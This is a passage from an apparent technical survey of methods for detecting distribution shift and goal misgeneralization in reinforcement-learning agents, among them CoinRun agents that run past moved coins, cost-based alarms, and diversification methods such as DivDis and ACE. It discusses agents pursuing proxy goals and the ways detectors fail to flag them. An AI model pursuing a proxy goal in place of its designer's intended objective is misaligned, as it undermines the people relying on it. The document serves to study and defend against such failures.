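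Prashant and colleagues also guarantee a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar transitions. To guarantee 95%, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of familiar errors, but about 95% of familiar errors exceed that threshold too. The guarantee also depends on unfamiliar transitions being at least as hard to reconstruct as familiar ones, which cannot be established from familiar data. The team acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and uses several autoencoders partly to reduce false alarms.

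### Patterns over many steps

A detector that examines one transition at a time can miss noise that carries over from each step to the next, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* describes as a risk for real machines such as drones. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore proposed DEXTER, which examines a window of recent observations. It treats each number in the observation, such as speed or tilt, as a separate time series and computes 794 statistics for each window, including the median, the skewness and how strongly successive values are correlated. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all the series.

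Aljaafari and colleagues reduced the 794 statistics to two in their own detector, DEEDEE. For a window of values $x_1,\dots,x_w$, it computes the mean and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

$$\bar x=\frac1w\sum_{i=1}^{w}x_i,\qquad k=b\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\Big)$$

The developer chooses the constants $b$ and $\sigma$. With $b=1.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the similarity is 1.5 for the window (1, 1, 1) and 0.20 for the window (0, 2, 1), even though both have the same mean. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

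The table averages the AUROCs that Aljaafari and colleagues report. They added correlated noise in CartPole and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. For the last row, they used Reacher and a second arm. They disturbed the arm's actions, changed its mass or pushed it.

| Disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
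| Disturbed actions, changed mass or a push | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The last row doesn't show some large differences between detectors. On four of the five severe disturbances to the Reacher arm, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored only between 0.65 and 0.72. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that a safe system may need both a detector like DEXTER for correlated noise and one like PEDM for sudden disturbances.

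A detector can score well in these tests without responding to harm. The tests defined noise levels by how much reward the agent lost. In CartPole, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.90 when the simpler kind of correlated observation noise reduced the agent's reward by 1%, and 0.93 when it halved the reward. An operator who saw only the alarms could hardly tell a trivial fault from a serious one.

### Benchmarks and a negative result

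*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on one LunarLander agent, with nine faults that begin a third of the way through an episode. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874. Two faults were hard for every detector. The best AUROC was 0.697 when the recorded readings arrived late, and 0.636 when the dynamics changed only while the main engine was firing.

PEDM was also the slowest detector to raise an alarm. On average it took 272 of the 334 steps that remained after a fault began, counting episodes that never produced an alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score on any held-out familiar transition, and under most faults its scores took a long time to exceed that. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.839 but needed only 49 steps.

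*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the benchmark to six environments and 15 detectors. With thresholds that about 5% of familiar steps exceed, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. Some of the faults were different, so the two delays are only roughly comparable, but the lower threshold probably explains much of the difference. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, which makes the shorter delay less impressive.

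The researchers' own detector, ACTI, draws on the idea from physics that some processes, such as a glass breaking, look wrong in reverse, while others, such as a pendulum swinging, look much the same. ACTI trains one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. It then checks whether the difference in fit between the two networks is unusual for that point in an episode. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER.

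But comparing the forward and backward networks did not improve detection. When Mittag and colleagues used only the forward network, the AUROC was not significantly different and alarms came about two steps sooner. The gains came from more ordinary parts of the design: averaging scores over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, giving the networks the agent's action as input added 0.010, and correcting for the time within the episode added 0.009.

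The time correction matters because prediction errors often rise during a normal episode. When Mittag and colleagues labelled everything after the first third of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, separated the "faulty" part from the rest. Their main results therefore compare each faulty episode with a fault-free copy at the same time step. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same precaution lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

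### Why the moved coin falls outside both categories

Moving the coin changes only the layout at the start of the level. The screen still shows the level correctly, each button does what it did in training, and touching the coin still ends the level and brings the reward. The moved coin is therefore neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly. If the state includes the whole level, the probability $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$ of each next state is also the same as in training.

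A trained network may still predict such a level badly, because it has never processed a picture of a coin with open ground behind it, and PEDM's score might then rise a little. But an unfamiliar backdrop could cause a larger error in the same way, since it covers far more of the picture. The clearest prediction error might come when the agent reaches the end wall and the level does not end. By then the agent has already passed the coin, as it had in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, where it asked for help too late.

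Another weakness of DEXTER and DEEDEE is that they score each series separately. In the four-square corridor, where only the pairing of coin and wall changes, the average of the two scores over many levels would stay exactly the same.

The fault called "correlation break" in *OOD-RL-Bench* shuffles the readings of some sensors in time, so the recorded signals jump about. One detector found it with an AUROC of 0.999, but the fault has little in common with the broken link between coin and wall.

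Prashant and colleagues count both a change in the dynamics and any state that the agent met too rarely in training as out-of-distribution. This broader definition probably covers the moved coin. Mittag and colleagues tested a simple detector for cases where an agent enters unfamiliar states but each step is still predictable. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of each state-action pair from the familiar ones. It ranked tenth of the 15 detectors, although none of the tests involved a rearranged level. With the moved coin, it would share a problem with other distance scores, which can rank a new backdrop as stranger than a coin in a new place.

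None of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared use reward, so their scores did not change when the researchers altered only the recorded reward. The AUROC of a control detector that did use reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the alteration grew. In CoinRun, the failure shows most plainly in the reward, because an agent that runs past the coin never receives any.

### Comparing new costs with a guarantee from training

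*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents detectors that use only the outcome of the task. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 if a robot lifts an object and 1 if it does not. A shift counts as out-of-distribution only if it raises the policy's average cost, so a new backdrop that does not affect the agent's performance is not out-of-distribution.

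Unlike regret, cost also rises when no policy could have done better, so a detector based on cost would flag a sideways force too strong for any CartPole agent.

The detector needs to know what cost to expect. The average from training is too optimistic, because training adjusted the policy to those particular environments. Farid and colleagues therefore use PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much higher the policy's true average cost is likely to be. They choose a distribution $P_0$ over policies before using the training environments, and training turns it into a new distribution $P$. They then draw one policy $\pi$ from $P$ and keep it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true average cost in environments like those in training is no higher than

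$$\bar C=C_S(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

Here $C_S(\pi)$ is the average cost in the $m$ training environments, and $D_2$ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks with more environments and grows with larger changes to that distribution. With 10,000 environments and $\delta=0.01$, the margin would be about 0.033 if training had not changed the distribution.

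After deployment, the developer collects $n$ independent runs and computes their average cost $C'$. If $C'$ is well above $\bar C$, either the runs were unlucky or the environments have become harder for this policy. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value, gives an upper limit on the probability of such bad luck:

$$p\le e^{-2n\tau^2},\qquad \tau=\max\{C'-\bar C,\,0\}$$

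Suppose the bound $\bar C$ is 0.2 and the robot fails in 6 of 10 runs. Then $\tau$ is 0.4 and the limit is $e^{-3.2}$, or about 0.04. A developer who accepts a 5% risk would raise the alarm. With five failures, the limit would be 0.17 and the developer would not raise it.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1. If each run simply succeeds or fails and the true failure rate is 0.2, the chance of six or more failures in 10 runs is 0.6% and the chance of five or more is 3.3%, so an exact calculation would already justify an alarm at five.

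Farid and colleagues' other test subtracts a margin of error from the new average and raises an alarm if the result is still above the bound:

$$\Delta C=C'-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}-\bar C>0$$

The false-alarm rate of this test is at most $\delta+\delta'$. The first term covers the chance that the training bound was wrong, and the second covers the chance that the new runs had unusually many failures. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\delta'=0.04$, the total is again 5%. The margin of error for 10 runs is 0.401, so six failures give $\Delta C=-0.001$, just too low to raise an alarm, while seven would raise one. The margin drops to 0.13 with 100 runs and 0.04 with 1,000.

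This limit applies to batches of harmless runs. It is not the chance that a particular alarm is false, although Farid and colleagues describe it that way at one point. If harmful shifts are rare, most alarms can be false even when the limit holds.

### What counts as a miss

The test based on a margin of error also limits how often the detector misses a shift. The developer computes a lower bound on the training cost in the same way as the upper bound. If the new average cost is below that lower bound by more than the margin of error, the detector reports that the environments are safe. If the result justifies neither an alarm nor an all-clear, the detector returns "unknown".

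In this guarantee, a miss means an all-clear for a harmful shift. "Unknown" does not count as a miss, so a detector could satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm. An all-clear is also hard to get, because the test requires evidence that the policy's cost has fallen since training. A policy that performed exactly as well as in training would almost never get one. If the lower bound on the training cost is 0.1, an all-clear at the settings above would take 161 runs without a failure, so 10 are not enough.

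Developers can adjust the error limits to suit the danger. In one setting, Farid and colleagues allow a false-alarm rate of 90% so that the detector wrongly declares a harmful shift safe at most 10% of the time. The detector then returns "unknown" less often and raises more alarms in environments where the cost differs only slightly from that in training.

### Mugs, bowls and a drone

In the first experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm to pick up mugs, using 500 simulated mugs. A run succeeded if the arm lifted the mug 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it. They report a bound of 0.1 on the policy's cost. The formula above gives a margin of at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so the reported 0.1 presumably comes from a tighter version of the bound. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, both tests raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation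 and three with a real arm. Neither test raised an alarm for mugs like those in training.

They also spread the mugs over a wider and wider area. The evidence for a shift grew steadily as the arm failed more often. In simulation, the tests raised alarms when the mugs' positions varied over 0.4 metres or more. With the real arm, the positions had to vary over at least 0.5 metres.

In the second experiment, a drone chose manoeuvres from depth images, which record the distance to whatever lies ahead, and the cost rose as it passed closer to obstacles. Farid and colleagues compared their cost-based tests with the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit, both computed from the drone's choice of manoeuvre. They changed the arrangement to four randomly placed obstacles, which barely changed the average cost (0.02 lower). The maximum softmax probability flagged every batch of 10 runs as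 novel and the largest logit flagged 98.6% of batches, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%.

That result follows largely from the design. Only the cost tests received the outcome of every run, and a test that uses only costs has nothing to detect when costs stay level. The comparison still shows how often a confidence score can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Both confidence scores also flagged courses that were easier than the training ones, and they exceeded the intended false-alarm rate even on new courses of the original kind. However, they flagged more batches than the cost tests did when a shift raised the cost only slightly.

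Farid and colleagues flew a real drone in wind of up to about 5 metres per second, created by a fan. The tests raised alarms when the wind was at full strength. Wind does not appear in a depth image, so a detector that examined only the drone's choice of manoeuvre would have been unlikely to notice it. Moving from simulation to a real drone is also a large change, but it did not raise the cost enough to trigger an alarm.

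The tests were less successful on courses with narrower gaps between obstacles. After 10 flights, the evidence for a shift had reached only 81%, below the 95% required for an alarm. The tests therefore returned "unknown", although Farid and colleagues had built these courses to be harder.

### Estimating harm without observing it

Farid and colleagues suggest replacing observed costs with predicted ones, so that the alarm could be raised before a robot fails. This works only if the predictions are accurate in the new environment, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal may predict its own success poorly. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level with or without a coin, so a test based on them would indicate good progress even as the agent ran past the coin.

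Classifiers have the same problem. A developer who has no labels for new images might estimate accuracy by averaging the classifier's top probability for each image. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with random noise, this method would have given an estimated error rate of 9%, although no label could be correct.

Better predictors could reduce these errors. But the two designers have identical training data, though one wants the coin and the other wants the wall, so no test could tell them apart without information about the objective. Observed costs provide that information, because a missed coin raises the cost only for the designer who wanted the coin.

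### The price of waiting for costs

Costs can distinguish between the two designers only if someone measures the right outcome. Farid and colleagues assume that a robot can observe its cost at the end of each run, which is reasonable when a camera can confirm that the gripper holds a mug. In CoinRun, a developer who measured cost by whether the agent reached the end of the level would find nothing wrong with an agent that ignored every coin. A developer could easily repeat, when building the monitor, the same mistake that let the agent learn a proxy goal.

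The tests also need several runs to detect a shift. Suppose a missed coin counts as a loss of 1 and the bound from training is an average loss of 0.1 per level. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed about 41% of moved coins. At that rate, Hoeffding's limit on the probability of so many misses, if the training bound still held, drops below 5% after about 16 levels. By then the agent has missed six or seven coins.

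If moved coins are rare, the alarm may never go off. Suppose only one level in 10 has a moved coin, and the agent fails on 41% of those levels and 5% of the others. Its average failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.41, or about 0.086. This is below the bound of 0.1, so more data would not help detect the shift. A developer who examined the moved-coin levels separately would see the problem quickly, but would first have to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

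Farid and colleagues give guarantees for a batch whose size the developer fixes in advance, and they leave continuous monitoring for later work. If a developer instead tests after every run and stops at the first alarm, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance can exceed 5%.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks. The developer can allow $0.05/(n(n+1))$ for the check after run $n$, since these amounts never add up to more than 0.05, however long the monitoring lasts. With a bound of 0.2, an alarm after the tenth run would then require nine failures instead of six. A robot that failed every time would set off the alarm after five runs, compared with three for a batch of fixed size. More refined methods would use the 5% more efficiently, but any method that permits constant checking must require stronger evidence at some of the checks.

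At the 5% level, the test can never raise an alarm after a single run, however badly that run went. Even if the bound from training were 0, one complete failure would give an upper limit of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, on the p-value. A few extra failures hardly matter in a game, but the delay could make the test useless for a drone that may break the first time it hits something.

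## Finding the shifts on which rival goals disagree

Tests based on an agent's performance can raise an alarm only after the agent has failed several times. A developer who can list the goals an agent might have learned can check earlier whether those goals call for different behaviour in a new situation. For example, reaching the coin and reaching the wall require the same moves whenever the coin is at the wall, whatever the backdrop looks like. They require different moves if the coin is elsewhere, so a detector could raise an alarm before the agent moves.

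In the four-square corridor, suppose one reward function pays 1 point for standing on the coin's square and another pays 1 point for standing on the wall's square. The novelty score is the share of squares on which the two payments differ:

| Level | Coin goal pays on squares 1–4 | Wall goal pays on squares 1–4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall on square 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
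| The same level with a green background | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Coin on square 2, wall on square 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 flags the moved coin and ignores the new background, whereas pixel distance ranked the new background as more unusual than the moved coin. The example works because both goals were specified in advance. Several methods instead try to learn candidate goals from data.

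### Training predictors to disagree

Networks trained separately may all learn the same proxy, so Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reward a network's predictors for differing from each other. Suppose all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A classifier could go by either the animal or the background and label every photograph correctly. The two rules disagree on a new photograph of a cow on sand, but if the photograph is unlabelled, it doesn't show which rule is correct.

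Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. The developer collects labelled training data and an unlabelled batch of inputs from the new situation.
2. A single network processes each input through shared layers and then through several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction.
3. Training pushes every head to predict the training labels correctly, and pushes each pair of heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled batch.
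4. A person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

With $f_i$ for head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for its answer on the unlabelled batch, the training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

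The first term penalizes wrong labels on the training data. The second is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The third stops a head from giving the whole batch the same label. Lee and colleagues aim for independent rather than opposite predictions because a head can contradict another on every input while using the same feature in reverse.

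The corridor shows why the unlabelled batch matters. Suppose one head predicts the coin's square and another predicts the wall's square. In ordinary levels the two squares always coincide, so the heads' mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39, and no pair of accurate heads can lower it. In a batch where the coin and wall move independently, the mutual information is 0, so this pair minimizes the second term while fitting the training data perfectly.

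Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training data appears over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick its better member raised that only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. Its heads used unlabelled photographs that included the missing combinations to find their alternative rules, and a developer may not have such photographs before deployment.

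A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and the two always matched in training. Maps of the pixels that influenced each head showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A similar map of an ordinary CoinRun frame might show whether a head responds to the coin or the wall.

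### Disagreement as an alarm

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses deliberate disagreement to detect harmful shifts, whereas DivDis uses it to build a better classifier. Its method, the Detectron, starts with a classifier already in use and trains new classifiers to match its performance on the training data while contradicting it on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. It then does the same with batches of familiar inputs that the original classifier never trained on. If the new batch is easier to contradict than 95% of the familiar ones, the Detectron reports a harmful shift.

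The new classifiers must fit the training data first, because otherwise they could contradict anything. Each disagreement therefore gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the batch size. In a batch of 10, all ten disagreements together have a total weight of 10/11, less than that of one additional correct training example.

With only 10 images, the disagreement version of the Detectron detected a change of hospital in microscope slides of lymph nodes in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best older method. For a subtle change in how researchers had collected everyday photographs, the figures were 37% and 33%. The original classifiers were less accurate under every shift tested, so these results do not show how often the Detectron would flag a harmless shift. If the new classifiers are trained for too long, they learn to contradict the original on almost every input, and their disagreement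 no longer distinguishes shifted inputs from familiar ones.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed a detector, D3M, to ignore harmless shifts without training new classifiers for each batch. The network learns a probability distribution over its logits, from which D3M draws many alternative sets of answers for each batch. The score is the largest share of the batch on which any one set differs from the network's usual answers. For instance, if three sets differ on 4, 7 and 5 of 100 inputs, the score is 0.07. D3M raises an alarm if the score reaches a high percentile of the scores from familiar batches.

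Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M flags harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones, under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels that might not hold for the moved coin. All the alternative answers come from the same features, which may leave out the coin. The alternatives also tended to match the usual answers, so the researchers made them more varied by sampling labels from the predicted probabilities. The score therefore partly measures ordinary uncertainty, which may be low in an agent that runs past a coin.

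### Two candidate rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied diversification to CoinRun with an agent they call ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE first trained on ordinary levels, where it learned which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. This sample covered at most 2,500 time steps and included no information about reward.

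ACE compared the sample with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. In the other version, a person saw one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and supplied a single bit of information by choosing between them. The agent then practised on moved-coin levels for 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

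These are the success rates on levels with the coin in a random place:

| Agent | What it received from moved-coin levels | Got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabelled images, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with human choice | Unlabelled images, one human choice and 100,000 steps of practice | 71.70% |

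The last agent beat the random policy by 16.20 percentage points, more than four times the standard agent's lead. Its behaviour also changed as expected. In one game level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from monsters that blocked the way to the end, while ACE jumped straight to a coin in front of the monsters.

The paper's title says that ACE solves goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on moved-coin levels. This practice was short compared with the 200 million steps of original training, but it would have been fairer to compare ACE with an agent that had the same amount of practice with the end-of-level reward. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not give the procedure that produced the two candidates, so it is hard to judge whether that procedure would find the right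 pair in another game.

Armstrong and colleagues did not test ACE as a detector. A simple detector based on ACE would compare the two estimated rewards for the current frame, but this could detect the shift too late. Neither goal gives any reward until the agent reaches the coin or the end of the level, so if the agent jumped over the coin, the estimates might not differ until it got to the wall. The corridor score avoids this problem because it compares the rewards on every square, including those the agent has not reached. A detector for CoinRun would similarly have to compare the best routes under each goal, for example by training a separate policy for each.

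### Candidates that are missing or trivial

Diversification works best when the unlabelled data break the training correlation to the right extent. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured that extent by the share of unlabelled inputs on which the proxy gives the right answer. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the training data while contradicting the first on the unlabelled data.

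With two classes, D-BAT worked best when the proxy was wrong on every unlabelled input, and DivDis worked best when the proxy was right on half of them. Moving away from these proportions lowered accuracy on the images of digits and vehicles by up to 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell to chance for both methods as the proportion of unlabelled inputs on which the proxy was right approached 1, because the unlabelled data then looked just like the training data.

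This is a problem for a deployed agent if moved coins are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in only 10% of new corridor levels, equally often on each of the other squares. The mutual information between the coin head and the wall head is then about 0.95, not far below the 1.39 of ordinary levels. If every new level also has a green background, a head can lower the loss further by changing its outputs whenever the background is green. This doesn't reduce its training accuracy, because green never occurred in training, so DivDis could end up with a pair of heads that differ in how they respond to the background.

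Such a candidate also produces false alarms. One example is the rule "go to the coin if the background is blue, otherwise go to square 1". If the background was always blue in training, this rule earned full reward, so the training data give no reason to reject it, although a person would find it absurd. On the green level in the table, it disagrees with the coin goal on half the squares, the same fraction as for the wall goal when the coin has moved.

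Conversely, the set may omit the goal that matters. In the corridor, 12 combinations of coin and wall never occurred in training, and a rule could send the agent to any of four squares in each. So 4¹², or almost 17 million, rules fit the training data, before counting backgrounds. Benoit and colleagues prove that variety alone does not solve this. With two classes and $n$ new inputs, there can be $2n-1$ candidates that each disagree with every other on at least half the inputs, while none does better than guessing.

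Adding candidates did not help much in practice either. On Waterbirds, the researchers used the second-best network to test whether more candidates could make up for a weaker choice, and the best D-BAT candidate scored 57.1% whether they trained two models or five. The choice of network and pretraining mattered more, with gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best options. The best network for one dataset was not the best for the other, so a developer could not rely on a network that had worked elsewhere.

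Even when the candidates are good, someone still has to identify the one the designer wants, by providing a few labels in DivDis or by choosing in ACE. A person who knows the objective can also dismiss disagreements about the background, although a large set of candidates may produce too many of them to review.

### Searching for distinguishing levels before deployment

A developer with a simulator can generate levels instead of waiting for unlabelled ones to arrive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an automatic level designer that searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. A policy that always runs right has no regret when the coin is at the end, so a designer that maximizes regret tends to choose levels where the coin is elsewhere, without needing a list of rival goals. Maximizing regret also doesn't favor impossible levels, where regret is zero because even the best policy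 earns nothing. A designer that searched for low reward could get stuck on those levels.

Two theorems compare this approach with ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so both theorems allow a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$. Let $\Lambda$ be a distribution over levels, and let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ over it. The policies that count as good enough under each kind of training are

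$$\Pi^{\text{avg}}_\varepsilon=\{\pi: G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \Pi^{\text{worst}}_\varepsilon=\{\pi:\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon\}$$

The first theorem concerns ordinary training. As before, distinguishing levels with margin $m$ make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels, and total reward under each goal lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ in $\Pi^{\text{avg}}_\varepsilon$ such that

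$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\quad\text{and}\quad G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})>\beta m$$

A policy can count as good enough in training and still pursue the proxy perfectly after deployment, losing substantial true reward. Suppose 1% of training levels have a moved coin and an average shortfall of up to 0.02 is acceptable in training. A policy that ignores moved coins loses at most 0.01 on average, so it is acceptable. The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

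The second theorem concerns training against the worst case:

$$\pi\in\Pi^{\text{worst}}_\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\le\varepsilon$$

Every policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible true reward after deployment. The designer could have chosen the distribution of deployment levels, so regret on it cannot exceed the worst case. In the example, the designer could present only levels with moved coins, and a policy that missed every coin would have a regret of 1, far above 0.02.

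The theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, which guarantees that some policy has zero regret everywhere. When part of the level is hidden, as in CoinRun, even the best single policy may have some regret in its worst case, and the bound loosens accordingly.

#### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share that ordinary training needed in order to avoid goal misgeneralization:

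| Grid world | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The experiments compared ordinary training with two kinds of level designer. PLR (prioritized level replay) samples levels from the usual generator and keeps replaying those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to levels, so it can explore variations on a difficult one. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods trained agents to fetch the cheese when only 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with even lower percentages.

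Each designer also needs an estimate of regret. One version of the estimate used a program that calculated the highest possible reward for each level. With this exact maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. The other version used the highest reward the agent had earned on the level, which is all a developer would usually have.

This practical estimate failed in the world with keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. High rewards are hard to get by chance when chests are scarce, so the designer undervalued the levels that the agent most needed to train on. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

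The designers also did poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. PLR cannot replay a level that the generator has never produced. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments, where its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Once its edits could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

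The original CoinRun generator never moves the coin, so someone would first have to make the coin's position adjustable, and to do that they would have to at least suspect that it might change. The level designer also needs the correct reward, just as the cost tests need the correct outcome.

Within those limits, the levels that a designer finds could also help with detection. A developer could use them as the unlabelled batch for DivDis, or to test whether a detector flags moved coins but ignores new backdrops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such levels only for training. The developer would have to separate out the levels where the agent failed from lack of skill, because regret includes those losses too.

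### Predicting which goal an agent will carry over

A developer could shorten the list of rival goals by predicting which ones an agent is likely to learn. Theory alone gives little guidance on this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere, but it does not establish when this will happen.

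In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then learned to reach a second kind of object. Some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward. A red cross leaves it unclear whether the agent should value redness or crosses, much as ordinary CoinRun levels leave it unclear whether the coin or the wall matters. To see which features the agents valued, the researchers put each agent in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes.

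The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal had nothing in common with the first.

Their model predicts these preferences from an agent's training history alone. It represents an object by a list $\phi$ with a 1 for each feature it has, and gives it the value $v=\phi^\top S w$. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how features influence each other. The numbers in $w$ change with training. If the agent trains without distractors until $w$ settles, a stage with goal $g$ changes $w$ to

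$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g^\top S w}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi_g$$

This update raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents learn their goals. It also changes the value of any object with related features. When an agent has to choose between objects $a$ and $b$, the model predicts that it will reach $a$ with probability

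$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 allows for reaching neither.

For an agent trained only on red crosses, the published values of $S$, $\tau$ and the starting $w$ give a value of about 0.57 for a blue cross and about −1.02 for a red plus sign. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross in about 57% of episodes, the red plus in about 12% and neither in the rest. A developer who wanted a red-seeking agent would have reason to test it on blue crosses first.

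The model picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% after Brown and Young rescaled the results to exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither. These figures come from agents also used to fit the model. However, the model's average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on training histories left out of the fit. Predicting all three outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so an agent's earlier goals help to predict its behaviour.

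Brown and Young obtained the model's 57 constants by observing many agents in situations that separated the candidate features. A developer with only ordinary CoinRun levels could not do the same. The experiments also used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training history. In the tests, agents chose between objects with different colours and shapes, whereas the CoinRun agent chooses between an object and a direction of travel.

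## Monitors that are told the objective

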